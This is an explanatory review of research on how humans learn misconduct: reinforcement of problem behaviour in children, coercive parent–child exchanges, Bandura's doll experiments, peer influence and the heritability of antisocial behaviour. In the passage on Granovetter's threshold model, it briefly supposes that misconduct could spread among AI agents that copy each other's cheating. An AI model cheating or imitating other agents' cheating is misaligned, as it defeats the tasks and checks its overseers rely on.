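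Hanley, Iwata and McCord (2003) reviewed 277 studies published before 2000. More than 95% of the 536 graphs showed a clear pattern. Escape was the cause in about 35% of cases, attention in 25%, sensory effects in 16% and access to objects in 10%, while about 14% had several causes. The results resemble those of the 152 cases, except that sensory effects had a smaller share, perhaps because the review included aggression and disruption as well as self-injury.

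*Functional analysis of problem behavior* (Melanson and Fahmie, 2023) later reviewed 1,333 outcomes from 326 studies published between 2012 and 2022. About 91% were clear. Escape was still the most common single cause, followed by sensory effects, attention and access to objects. But 39% of the clear outcomes had several causes, far more than in the earlier review.

Much of the apparent change in children may come from changes in researchers' methods. Researchers now often analyze several behaviors together, which can mix up the causes of different behaviors. Some also use a newer format in which they interview the parents and then combine all the consequences the parents mention in a single test. If a child gets attention, a toy and a break at the same moment, the test can show that the combination matters but not which part of it she wanted.

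A functional analysis can also create the pattern it is supposed to detect. Beavers and colleagues (2013) found that testing whether access to objects keeps a behavior going, without a prior reason to suspect that it does, could produce a false positive. Presumably a child who gets a favorite toy back each time she screams can learn during the test that screaming works. So a clear result doesn't show how the behavior began. A child might first have hit her head because of an earache, then continued because people came running, even after the earache was gone.

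The function also varies with the behavior. Nevill, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment*, examined 14 autistic hospital patients aged 5 to 21 who ran away from their caregivers. Access to objects or activities reinforced the running in ten cases and sensory effects did in six, including two cases with both causes. Attention played a part in only three cases, and never on its own.

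These percentages describe the people clinicians and researchers chose to study. More than 90% of participants in the studies that Hanley and his colleagues reviewed had developmental disabilities. In Melanson and Fahmie's later review, nearly 90% of the studies included children and about 75% included autistic people. *The Prevalence of Self-injurious Behaviour in Autism* supports the learning account for people with an intellectual disability, but cites early evidence that self-injury in autistic people without one may need a different psychological explanation.

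### Treatment as a test of the cause

The demand condition both gives the child a task and lets her end it by hurting herself. She might hurt herself there because tasks upset her, even if she had never learned that doing so brings relief. Treatment helps to separate these explanations, because a treatment based on the wrong cause should fail or even make matters worse.

Ignoring a child's outbursts should reduce them if attention keeps them going. But Iwata warns that if escape from work keeps them going, ignoring them can reinforce the behavior, because an adult who turns away also stops asking the child to work.

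Carr and Durand (1985), in *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, built a treatment on this reasoning for four children with developmental disabilities who were aggressive, had tantrums or injured themselves. The researchers first gave the children easy tasks with constant attention, easy tasks with less attention, and difficult tasks with constant attention. Some children behaved worse when they got less attention, some when the tasks were difficult, and some in both situations.

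The researchers then taught the children to ask for what they seemed to need. A child who misbehaved when attention was scarce learned to ask "Am I doing good work?", and the teacher responded with praise. A child who misbehaved when the work was hard learned to say "I don't understand", and the teacher helped. Problem behavior fell to low levels in all four children. The researchers also taught each child a phrase that did not match the cause, such as asking for praise when the problem was difficult work. Those phrases did not produce the same improvement, so learning to speak up was not enough by itself.

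The result does not fully rule out that the children hurt themselves only because the tasks upset them, since help also makes a task less upsetting. A later experiment by Iwata and colleagues (1990), *Experimental analysis and extinction of self-injurious escape behavior*, tested this more strictly. Six participants whose self-injury had been most frequent in the demand condition continued to receive instructions, but hurting themselves no longer ended the task. Self-injury fell markedly or stopped in all six. If the tasks had caused it only by upsetting them, removing the escape should not have reduced it.

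Therapists now combine both methods in functional communication training. They teach the child a request that produces the same result as the problem behavior, and they try to keep the problem behavior from producing that result. Even if wanting attention is a biological drive, the treatment leaves that want in place and changes only what the child does to satisfy it.

The best recent evidence comes from a randomized trial by Hall, Monlux and colleagues (2020), *Telehealth-enabled behavioral treatment for problem behaviors in boys with fragile X syndrome*. Fragile X syndrome, the most common known inherited cause of intellectual disability, often comes with aggression and self-injury. The trial compared 30 boys who received functional communication training with 27 who continued their usual care. Therapists visited each treated boy's home to analyze his behavior, then coached a parent by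 video for 12 weeks. Social consequences were keeping the behavior going in 28 of the 30 treated boys, and most of the 28 had more than one such cause.

On a parent questionnaire about aggression, self-injury, tantrums and mood, the treated boys improved by 6.4 points and the others by 1.4. The groups differed by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between children). Trials of the antipsychotic drug risperidone in autistic children have found effects of about the same size. During treatment sessions, problem behavior fell by 91% on average.

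The parents knew which treatment their sons were getting, which could have influenced their answers. The 91% figure comes only from treated boys, in sessions where a therapist was coaching the parent, so the smaller effect on the questionnaire probably better reflects ordinary life. The trial does show that even when an inherited condition puts a child at high risk of aggression, other people's reactions can help keep the aggression going, and changing those reactions can reduce it.

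An earlier trial with 38 autistic children found an effect size of 1.57, but it too relied on observations during treatment sessions. Coffey and colleagues (2020) reviewed 17 studies of the newer, interview-based form of analysis and reported that treatments based on it reduced problem behavior by about 90% or more. But only a fifth of the studies checked whether the gains lasted, and about half checked whether they extended to other settings or people.

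Results from a hospital look less clear. Luehring, Ryland and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Data on Behavioral Profiles of Youth with Neurodevelopmental Disorders and Trauma*, examined the records of 21 young psychiatric patients who had experienced abuse or other disturbing events. Relief from demands was the most common reason for the behavior, identified in 43% of the analyses, but 29% were inconclusive. Treatment reduced the target behaviors by 72% on average. There was no untreated group, but for 20 of the 21 patients the therapists started the treatment, withdrew it and started it again. This design can show whether the behavior changes along with the treatment, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't do.

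In *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues (2026) counted 250 uses of functional communication training in articles from 2014 to 2024, and only 2.4% involved adults. The evidence that reinforcement keeps problem behavior going is therefore strong for children with developmental disabilities but much weaker for people whose misconduct gets them into trouble with an employer or the police.

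### How parents and children reinforce each other

In these experiments, the adults follow a protocol. At home, a child's behavior also reinforces what the parents do. The psychologist Gerald Patterson, who observed the families of aggressive boys, described the result in *Coercive Family Process* (1982). A typical exchange goes like this:

1. A father tells his son to turn off a video game.
2. The son screams.
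3. The father lets him keep playing.
4. The son stops screaming.

The father gave in when his son screamed, and the son then stopped screaming. Each is more likely to do the same next time, because the son's screaming ended the demand and the father's giving in ended the screaming. Learning to repeat a behavior because it stops something unpleasant is called negative reinforcement. Neither needs to have planned this, and the father may be well aware that he is making things worse in the long run.

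The exchanges can also escalate. If the father tries to be firm but gives in after five minutes, he has reinforced five minutes of screaming. Patterson thought that children who learn at home that aggression works also use it with teachers and other children. Those who become delinquent may then find friends who reward their misconduct.

Snyder and Patterson (1995) tested the theory by observing 20 pairs of mothers and sons, half of them with an aggressive boy. The more successfully aggression ended conflicts compared with the other things a boy tried, the more he used it. So a tactic that seldom works can become a habit if talking and complaining work even less often.

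Studies that follow families over time help show whether coercion or misbehavior comes first. In *Coercive family process and early-onset conduct problems from age 2 to school entry*, Smith, Dishion and colleagues (2014) followed 731 families. Coercive exchanges between parent and child predicted that the child would become less obedient. Defiant and aggressive behavior in the child did not consistently predict more coercion later, which counts against the idea that difficult children simply provoke it. Teachers also rated children as more defiant at ages seven and eight if coercion had persisted in their families. But a study that only follows families can't rule out other causes that affect both parent and child, such as poverty or a shared temperament.

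Parent training gives a better test because researchers can randomly assign families to it. Parents learn to praise good behavior, give clear instructions and respond to misbehavior with mild, consistent consequences instead of giving in. Furlong, McGilloway and colleagues (2012) combined 13 trials with children aged 3 to 12 for the medical research network Cochrane. Conduct problems fell by 0.53 standard deviations according to parents and 0.44 according to independent assessments. The similar figures suggest that parents were not just reporting what they hoped to see.

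*Testing the Oregon delinquency model with 9-year follow-up of the Oregon Divorce Study* (Forgatch, Patterson and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial with 238 recently separated mothers and their sons. Over nine years, the boys whose mothers had been offered training had fewer arrests and lower teacher ratings of delinquency than the others. Since the mothers were assigned at random, the training very likely caused the difference.

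These trials show that training parents to respond differently can reduce their children's misconduct, including, in the Oregon trial, behavior that led to arrest. They support Patterson's theory less directly. The courses teach several skills together, such as supervision and problem solving, so the trials do not prove that the improvement came from parents no longer rewarding tantrums.

### Likes and outrage in healthy adults

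When Hanley and his colleagues wrote their review in 2003, nobody had published a functional analysis of problem behavior in adults without disabilities. Social media provide some evidence about this group, because platforms record what people post and how much approval they get for it. Developers also use likes and votes to train some AI systems.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, asked whether likes affect how soon people post again. They analyzed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and other sites with a reinforcement learning model. In the model, a person tracks the average rate at which likes arrive and weighs the effort of posting against the likes missed by waiting, so they post sooner when likes are plentiful. The model described people's behavior well, although individuals differed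 in how strongly they responded to likes.

Something else, such as an exciting event, could have led people in these records both to post more often and to receive more likes. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post humorous pictures whenever they wanted, and controlled how many likes each person received. People posted sooner when they received more likes, so the likes had a causal effect.

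Unlike posting a picture, expressing moral outrage can do harm. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) used software to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who had received more likes and shares than usual for outrage expressed more of it afterward. The effect was small. If likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled one day, the researchers would expect that user to express 2 to 3% more outrage the next day.

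In two experiments with 240 participants in total, people chose which posts to share on a simulated social network. When outraged posts earned more likes, participants became more likely to choose them. This makes it more plausible that approval caused at least some of the change on Twitter, which the researchers could only observe.

A small daily effect could matter if it accumulated over months, but the study did not show that it does. Outrage is also an imperfect example of misconduct because it is sometimes justified and seldom breaks a rule. The experiments support the more limited claim that approval can make healthy adults more hostile in public, even when they face no threat and nobody tells them to be hostile.

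Likes only partly explained how much outrage Twitter users expressed. Users also adjusted their outrage to what was normal among the people they followed, and those in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes. They could see from other people's posts what kind of message was welcome, so they had less need to learn it by trial and error.

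## Do people learn misconduct from one another?

People can learn a behavior by watching others and seeing what happens to them, which psychologists call social learning. Twitter users, for example, can see which posts others welcome before they write any of their own. Social learning could spread misconduct faster than reward alone, because someone who watches a thief doesn't have to discover the method by trial and error. In experiments, children copy violent acts that nobody has rewarded, and teenagers break a rule much more often when they believe most others do. It is harder to tell whether friends make teenagers delinquent in ordinary life, because delinquents may choose one another as friends.

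### The doll experiments

The psychologist Albert Bandura ran the best-known experiments on this question. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, studied 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. A third watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet adult, and a third watched nobody. The researchers had matched the groups for how aggressive the children already were.

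Each child who watched an adult sat in one corner of a room, making pictures with potato prints and stickers. In the opposite corner, the adult had a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflated doll called Bobo. With some children, the adult played quietly with the construction set for ten minutes and ignored the doll. With others, the adult started the same way but began attacking the doll after about a minute. The adult sat on it and punched its nose, hit its head with the mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things such as "Sock him in the nose". Nobody told the children to watch or rewarded the adult.

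The experimenter then slightly annoyed all the children by letting them play with attractive toys for about two minutes before saying she was saving these for other children. Finally, each child spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns and peaceful toys such as crayons and a tea set. The adult from earlier was not in the room.

Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the children's behavior. Boys who had watched an aggressive man averaged 25.8 for copying his physical attacks, and girls averaged 7.2. After an aggressive woman, the averages were 12.4 for boys and 5.5 for girls. Among children who had watched nobody, the averages were 2.0 for boys and 1.2 for girls. About a third of the children who had seen an aggressive adult also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no other child did. This suggests that they were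 copying the adult and not just venting annoyance.

Ordinary punching, however, did not differ significantly between the groups, and boys who had not watched an adult punched the doll about as much as the others. The children evidently didn't need an example to hit a doll, but learned a particular way of attacking it from the adult.

The experiment was small, with six children for each combination of the child's sex, the adult's sex and the adult's behavior. The man who played the male adult also scored all the sessions. He usually did not know which group a child was in, but he could easily guess when a child picked up the mallet and repeated his phrases. A second observer independently scored half the sessions and agreed closely with him. The differences in copying are also so large that biased scoring is unlikely to explain them.

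### Learning an act and performing it

Bandura then tested whether children's imitation depends on what happens to the person they watch. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes the experiment, published in 1965. Some children saw the aggressive adult rewarded, some saw the adult punished, and some saw no consequences. Children who saw the punishment copied fewer of the attacks than the other two groups.

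Bandura then offered all the children stickers and juice for every act they could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had learned just as much as the others, but had held back because of what they expected to happen. People can therefore learn an act without performing it, and a change in incentives may be enough to bring it out. This makes good behavior weak evidence that someone has never learned how to misbehave.

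Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, concluded more broadly that consequences mainly give people information about what works and an incentive to do it. People can also get this information without experiencing the consequences themselves. For example, homeowners who have never had a fire still buy fire insurance. He considered reinforcement a powerful way to regulate behavior that people have already learned, but an inefficient way to create new behavior, such as teaching a teenager to drive by waiting for the right movements to occur and rewarding them.

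Watching others also helps explain why people first try an act that reward can then strengthen. Bandura and colleagues pointed out that someone else's example can lead people to do things they would almost never have tried alone.

Bandura also criticized psychologists who explained behavior by inner drives. In his view, they inferred a hostile impulse from a person's bad temper and then used the impulse to explain the temper. He added that one inner force can't account for a person who is aggressive toward some people and gentle with others. He aimed this criticism at theories of unconscious impulses, and it is weaker against hunger, which researchers can measure by the hours since the last meal. But it applies to anyone who attributes each harmful act to a drive for dominance without independent evidence of that drive.

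The 1965 experiment could still support the view that misconduct requires biological drives. The children were offered juice, a primary reinforcer, so appetite may have given them a reason to perform what they had learned. In the 1961 experiment nobody offered the children anything, but they had just lost their toys and may have been angry, or they may have enjoyed the game. The experiments show that children can learn how to do something violent without being rewarded for it, but not that their reasons for doing it had nothing to do with biology.

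Another, simpler objection is that hitting a toy isn't really aggression. The children may have seen the inflated doll as something meant to be hit. According to EBSCO's overview of social learning, researchers still want to know whether the children's behavior carries over to other situations. Galanaki and Malafantis (2022), in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, regard the imitation as playful. They propose that the children identified with a threatening adult to master their anxiety, but acknowledge that research data do not support this interpretation.

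The objection is largely right, because attacking the doll harmed nobody and broke no rule. An adult had just shown the children how to use the toy, and Bandura and his colleagues accepted that the children may have taken this as permission. The children did have opinions about who was allowed to fight. One objected to the aggressive woman because "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies", while another praised the man as "a good fighter like Daddy". The experiments are good evidence that people can learn violent acts from one another, but a study of misconduct must also include a victim or a rule that can be broken.

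### A social learning theory of crime

The sociologist Edwin Sutherland had already argued that people learn crime from those close to them. They pick up techniques and also "definitions", his word for attitudes that make breaking the law seem acceptable or wrong. In his theory, people turn to crime when the attitudes that favor it outweigh those that forbid it. Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers combined this idea with Skinner's work on reinforcement in 1966, and Akers later developed the result into a social learning theory of crime. It has four parts, which a hypothetical girl who takes up shoplifting can illustrate:

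- Association is contact with people who break the law or approve of doing so. The girl starts spending her afternoons with friends who shoplift.
- Definitions are the attitudes she learns from them, for example that a big store won't miss a lipstick.
- Differential reinforcement is the balance of rewards and punishments. She gets the lipstick and her friends' admiration, and no guard stops her.
- Imitation is copying what she sees, such as the way her friends distract the clerk.

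Travis Pratt and colleagues (2010) combined earlier tests of the theory in *The Empirical Status of Social Learning Theory*. Association and definitions had fairly strong links to crime, while differential reinforcement and imitation had modest links at best.

Reinforcement is central to the theory, but it may do worse than association in surveys partly because it is harder to measure. A questionnaire can measure how many of a teenager's friends steal much more easily than what followed each of the teenager's own thefts. Experiments that control the consequences, like those with self-injuring children, give much stronger evidence for reinforcement. The survey result for association may also be flawed, because delinquents would tend to have delinquent friends even if friends had no influence on each other.

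### Laughter as a reward

In *Deviancy Training in Male Adolescent Friendships* (1996), Thomas Dishion and his colleagues looked for reinforcement between friends by filming 13- and 14-year-old boys talking with a friend. Coders classified what the boys said as talk about breaking rules or ordinary talk, and noted whether the response was laughter or a pause. When both boys were delinquent, they tended to laugh at talk about breaking rules, and more such talk followed. Other pairs gave it little encouragement and laughed at other things.

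Boys whose friends laughed at rule-breaking talk tended to become more delinquent over the next two years, even when the researchers controlled for earlier delinquency. Dishion called this process deviancy training. It resembles Patterson's coercive exchanges, in which parents and children also reinforce each other's behavior, but the friends give each other something pleasant instead of relief.

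Laughter can also reward behavior more serious than talk. *When Being Bad Feels Good* (Moore, Tam and Allen, 2024) describes a study of 573 children in which classmates identified the part each child played in bullying. Some children laughed and egged the bully on without attacking the victim themselves. In a separate experiment with 170 children, 23% were amused by bullying scenarios. A bully with an audience like this may be rewarded with laughter every time, even if the victim has nothing worth taking.

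Dishion could not randomly assign boys to friends who laugh, so some other difference between the pairs might explain why some boys became more delinquent. The experiments with likes make his interpretation more believable because they showed that approval can increase hostile posts. But approval for sharing an angry post is very different from approval for theft.

If friends train each other in this way, treating delinquents in groups could backfire by giving them an audience. Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin argued in *When Interventions Harm* (1999) that this had happened. In one program, high-risk teenagers who met in groups later smoked more than similar teenagers who had not joined a group, and teachers reported more delinquency among them. In a much older program, boys who had gone to summer camp more than once fared worse as adults than matched boys who had received no help.

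Bahr Weiss and colleagues (2005) later combined the results of many treatment studies and found little sign that group treatment generally makes antisocial young people worse. Both findings could be right. A summer camp gives boys many hours together with little supervision, while a therapist leading a weekly session can change the subject when someone starts boasting. Members of a therapy group may also have delinquent friends already, in which case an hour with a few more would make little difference.

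### When most others break the rule

An experiment in Dutch schools avoided the problem that people choose their own peers, because the researchers decided what participants learned about others. In *Determinants of Rule‐Breaking in Adolescence*, Hoyer, Sijtsema and colleagues (2025) tested 629 pupils, 296 aged 11 to 15 and 333 aged 16 to 19.

Each pupil moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light. The instructions said the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Pupils started with 20 tickets in a lottery for a €20 voucher and lost one ticket for every second they took to finish. Pupils who obeyed the rule therefore lost more than half their tickets. When pupils had no information about others, 59% broke the rule. In another version, the light turned yellow before it turned green, and 73% broke the rule, mainly because a fifth of the pupils went on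 yellow. The rule was the same, but the yellow light gave pupils more room to interpret it in their own favor.

The researchers then asked what the pupils would do if 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 earlier participants had broken the rule. The pupils had a reason to answer truthfully, because their answer for the scenario that matched what other pupils had done determined how many tickets they received. As the number of rule-breakers rose from 10 to 90, the share who broke the rule rose from 17.6% to 67.2% among younger pupils and from 30.3% to 79.0% among older pupils. These increases of nearly 50 percentage points were larger than the increase of about 35 points in a similar experiment with adults.

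Some pupils ignored the others entirely:

| | Younger pupils | Older pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule whatever others did | 13.5% | 28.7% |
| Kept the rule whatever others did | 28.0% | 18.3% |
| Kept it until enough others broke it | 55.5% | 53.0% |

Most of the pupils who switched did so when 50 or 70 of the 100 others broke the rule. Girls were more likely than boys to take others into account (64% versus 45%), and boys were about twice as likely as girls to break the rule regardless of what others did.

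Good examples also seem to have had an effect. Among the 551 pupils whose answers followed a clear pattern, 176 broke the rule both times when deciding alone but kept it in the scenarios where few others broke it. Part of this change may have come from practice, since every pupil did the tasks in the same order and other researchers have found that people obey this rule more often when they repeat the task.

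The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how misconduct can spread when people react to what others do. In a group of 100 people, one might break a rule regardless of the others, another once one person has broken it, another once two people have, and so on up to 99. The first person then sets off a chain that ends with all 100 breaking the rule. But if the person who needed one example needs two instead, only the first person breaks the rule. Two nearly identical groups can therefore behave very differently. The model doesn't depend on biological drives, so it could also apply to AI agents if they copy each other's cheating.

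Rule-breaking would probably have spread among the Dutch pupils from a low level, but not to everyone, because some pupils always kept the rule. If 10% of a group of older pupils broke the rule and the whole group then reacted as older pupils did in the scenarios, about 30% would break it next. If 90% broke it, the share would fall to about 79%.

Hoyer and colleagues also tested whether seeing others break the rule changed the pupils' judgments. The pupils rated how acceptable most people would find it to break the rule, then saw what six others had chosen and rated it again. When all six had broken the rule, the average rating rose slightly, but only 32% of pupils changed their rating. The two tasks aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that many people follow a bad example without coming to believe the behavior is acceptable. In Akers's terms, association can apparently affect behavior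 without first changing a person's definitions.

Breaking this rule hurt nobody, and pupils know that drivers may sometimes go on yellow. Only one pupil in each session could win the voucher, which may have encouraged pupils to compete. The peers appeared only as numbers on a screen. Real friends might have a stronger influence because they can laugh at someone or exclude them, but real misconduct also carries the risk of punishment.

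### Do delinquents choose delinquent friends?

Outside experiments, teenagers choose their own friends, and some criminologists have long argued that delinquents resemble their friends because they choose people like themselves. To separate this selection from influence, researchers ask all the pupils in a class or grade who their friends are and what offenses they have committed, then repeat the questions later. If a boy was already stealing when he made friends with a thief, that points to selection, whereas starting afterward points to influence. A statistical model also has to allow for other reasons people become friends, such as being of the same sex or having a friend in common.

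*The Short-Term Dynamics of Peers and Delinquent Behavior* (Weerman, Wilcox and Sullivan, 2017) reviews earlier studies of this kind, whose results differ widely. Knecht and colleagues found that pupils chose friends who were about as delinquent as they were, but that the friends' delinquency did not then change their own. An earlier study by Weerman found that delinquency did not affect the choice of friends, but that friends had a modest influence on delinquency. Haynie and colleagues found clear evidence that people both chose friends by delinquency and were influenced by them.

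Weerman, Wilcox and Sullivan suspected that surveys a year apart miss much of what happens, because teenage friendships change quickly. They surveyed 155 ninth graders at a Kentucky high school five times, about two weeks apart. Pupils tended to choose friends with similar attitudes toward delinquency, but not friends with similar levels of delinquent behavior. They also did not become more like their friends in how often they offended. Changes in offending were related to changes in how much time pupils spent with friends without adults or a planned activity, and to changes in their alcohol and marijuana use.

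This suggests that friends can influence each other without any lasting learning. They may provide an opportunity, an audience or a dare, and the effect may end when they part. Even active young offenders commit crimes in only about 2% of their waking hours, so the situation must matter a great deal. However, ten weeks may be too short for friends to change each other's attitudes, and with 155 pupils the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

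Over a longer period, attitudes do seem to have a small role. Brewer, Saunders and colleagues (2020), in *Antisocial cognition as a mediator of the peer influence effect*, followed 683 British adolescents with serious behavior problems. Those with more delinquent friends at six months were slightly more accepting of fighting at 12 months, and those more accepting of fighting behaved worse at 18 months. But a difference of one standard deviation in delinquent friends predicted, through attitudes, a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations in later behavior. The total effect of delinquent friends was not statistically significant.

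Selection can't be the whole explanation, since the Dutch pupils changed their answers in response to peers they had not chosen. But the network studies suggest that delinquents and their friends influence each other less than their resemblance implies, and the strong result for association in Pratt's review is probably partly due to selection.

### Excuses

People who break a rule they believe in may feel guilty. Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the excuses that make a violation feel allowed. A teenager might say that everyone does it, that others have done worse, or that the victim deserves it. These excuses let people keep their moral standards while making an exception for what they are about to do.

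People can know a rule without feeling guilty about breaking it. In an experiment that Moore and colleagues describe, 98% of four-year-olds knew that stealing was wrong, but 80% of these children expected a thief to feel good because he had got what he wanted. Older children more often expect a wrongdoer to feel bad. Excuses presumably become useful only then, since someone who feels no guilt doesn't need them.

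People may learn excuses for misconduct from their friends, and people who make excuses may feel more comfortable with delinquent friends. Decrop and McCart (2026), in *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It*, tested both possibilities with data on 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix. In 11 interviews over seven years, the offenders rated their agreement with statements such as "Kids cannot be blamed for misbehaving if their friends pressured them" and reported how many of their friends committed various offenses.

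As the offenders grew up, they made fewer excuses and reported fewer delinquent friends. Those who began with more excuses also tended to begin with more delinquent friends, and those who gave up their excuses faster tended to report a faster drop in delinquent friends. These correlations were substantial, between about 0.5 and 0.6.

The evidence that having delinquent friends causes people to make excuses, or the reverse, is much weaker. Decrop and McCart checked whether an unusually high score on one measure predicted a change in the other at the next interview. Having more delinquent friends predicted slightly more excuses in three of the ten intervals. Making more excuses predicted more delinquent friends in two intervals but fewer in two others. All these effects were small. A common cause, such as growing maturity or closer supervision, could explain why both measures fell over the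 years. The offenders also reported their friends' behavior themselves, so those most eager to excuse their own offenses may have exaggerated how many of their friends committed offenses too.

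## How much of human misconduct does biology explain?

The children and teenagers who learned misconduct from rewards and from one another had inherited bodies and brains, so learning may only have steered drives they already had. Biology does contribute a great deal to human misconduct. Genes account for part of the difference between people who offend and people who don't, toddlers hit without being taught to, and many young offenders enjoy what they do. The implications for a machine are less clear, because the same biology also underlies people's honesty and kindness.

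### Twins and adopted children

Researchers estimate the influence of genes on antisocial behavior, their term for violence, theft and other serious rule-breaking, by comparing relatives. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. In the simplest model, twins resemble each other for two reasons, their genes (A) and the home they share (C):

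correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.70 and fraternal twins at 0.45, A is 0.50 and C is 0.20. The remaining 0.30 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error. Researchers call A the heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in their genes.

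These invented correlations give about the same shares that *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors* (2024) reports for antisocial behavior, 50% for genes and 20% for the shared home. Estimates vary a good deal. Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and environmental influences on antisocial behavior*, combined 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed 32% of the differences to genes whose effects add up, plus another 9% to genes that act in combination. A 2010 meta-analysis by Ferguson, which *Unraveling the Genetic Etiology of Adult Antisocial Behavior* cites, put the genetic share at 56%. For planned aggression, *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* lists estimates from 0% to 64%, depending partly on who rated the children.

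The twin method assumes that identical twins' upbringings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect behavior. A 2003 commentary, *Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, rejected Rhee and Waldman's conclusion because environmental influences can distort both twin and adoption studies. But adoption studies don't depend on the assumption about twins. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, describe an American study of more than 500 children adopted, on average, within days of birth. A history of antisocial behavior in the birth parents predicted callous behavior in the children at 27 months. Conditions in the womb could explain some of this, but genes very likely matter, though nobody can state their share precisely.

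DNA studies have produced much lower estimates than twin studies. Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior*, analyzed the DNA of 85,359 people. Together, the variants they measured explained 7.7% of the differences in antisocial behavior. Scores that added up a person's variants explained at most 3.9% in new groups of people, and often less. Only one gene, FOXP2, stood out, and researchers know it mainly from a rare speech disorder. The results show no sign of a single gene for crime and suggest that a great many genes have tiny effects. Part of the gap between 7.7% and the 50% from twin studies probably exists because DNA studies like this one miss rare variants, and twin studies may also overestimate heritability.

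Heritability describes differences within a population, so a figure of 50% doesn't mean that half of a burglar's motive came from genes. It also leaves out whatever everyone has in common, which matters more for the no-drives argument. If all people felt the same hunger, hunger would add nothing to the heritability of theft, even if it caused every theft. The heritability of misconduct, whether high or low, therefore can't establish whether drives cause it.

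Heritability also varies with age and neighborhood. *Genetics of child aggression, a systematic review* (2024) reports that among Tennessee twins, genes explained 20% of the differences in aggressive symptoms at ages 9 to 13 and 47% at ages 14 to 17. Rhee and Waldman had found the opposite trend, with higher heritability in childhood than later. Hyde and colleagues report that antisocial behavior is less heritable in poorer neighborhoods. One explanation is that crime pays better there and examples of it are more common, so more young people get into trouble regardless of their genes.

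### How genes work through learning

Some genes may influence misconduct by changing what a child learns. Hyde and colleagues link conduct problems to fearlessness, strong responses to reward, and weak responses to punishment. A child who hardly minds being scolded will learn little from it, but may quickly learn to scream to get what they want.

Children also influence how adults treat them. In the adoption study, a personality trait of the birth parents predicted anger in the child at age four and a half. The child's anger predicted hostility from the adoptive parents at six, which predicted more behavior problems at seven. The adoptive parents shared no genes with the child, so the child's inherited temper apparently helped bring out their hostility. This resembles the exchanges between parents and children that Gerald Patterson described. A twin study would count much of this chain as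 genetic, even though part of it is parent and child reinforcing each other's behavior.

Parenting may weaken the link between genetic risk and misconduct. When adoptive parents praised and encouraged their toddlers a lot, the birth mother's antisocial history no longer predicted callous behavior. In a trial of a program for parents, children at high genetic risk benefited, while those at low risk did about equally well with or without it. But *Less Positive Parenting Appears to be a Consequence, Rather Than a Cause* (Di Dio, Shewark and colleagues, 2026), which followed twins over time, concluded that misbehavior makes parents less warm rather than the reverse. Randomized trials of parent training remain the better evidence that parents' responses affect behavior, since a child's genes can't influence which group a family is assigned to.

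### Testosterone and drugs

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun connected dominance with testosterone. In people, the hormone's link to aggression is weak. Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined the available studies in 2020 and found a correlation of about 0.05 between testosterone levels and aggression, which means testosterone accounts for less than 1% of the differences in aggression between people. When researchers gave volunteers testosterone, the average effect on aggression was not statistically significant.

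These results don't rule out a role for testosterone. Laboratory studies usually measure mild aggression, such as taking points from an opponent, and a hormone level on one day may reveal little about a person's development. Hyde and colleagues note that exposure to more testosterone before birth is associated with lower empathy and more aggression. But boys and girls differ little in problem behavior during their first years, and the reviewers attribute part of the gap that appears by age four to how adults raise them.

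Drugs provide clearer examples of crime that serves a bodily appetite. In a 2004 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 32% of state prisoners said they had committed their offense under the influence of drugs, and 17% said they had committed it to get money for drugs. That motive was more common among property offenders (30%) than among violent offenders (10%).

Craving for a drug is a bodily need, although nobody is born with it, so the 17% of prisoners who said they had offended for drug money fit well with the argument that misconduct comes from biological drives. The 32% who were intoxicated during their crimes are harder to interpret, because the drug may not have caused the crime. *Childhood Antisocial Behavior and Adolescent Alcohol Use Disorders* suggests that the same genes may lead people both to use drugs and to break rules. More than four in five prisoners did not say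 they had offended for drug money, so craving can explain only a minority of their crimes.

### Aggression in toddlers

The psychologist Richard Tremblay and his colleagues found that physical aggression peaks before children start school. Tremblay had begun his research on disruptive children with a social learning approach like Bandura's. If children learned violence from examples, as that approach holds, they should become more violent as they grow up and see more of it.

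For *Risk Factors Associated With Boys' and Girls' Developmental Trajectories of Physical Aggression*, Teymoori, Côté, Tremblay and colleagues (2018) followed 2,223 children born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. Mothers, then teachers and finally the children reported how often the child got into fights, attacked others, or hit, bit and kicked. On a scale from 0 to 6, the mothers' average rating rose from 0.69 at 18 months to 1.37 at three and a half years, then fell to 0.92 at eight. Teachers' ratings fell from 0.57 at age six to 0.18 at 13. About 6% of the boys remained highly aggressive according to their teachers and themselves, or 3% when the researchers included boys with less complete records.

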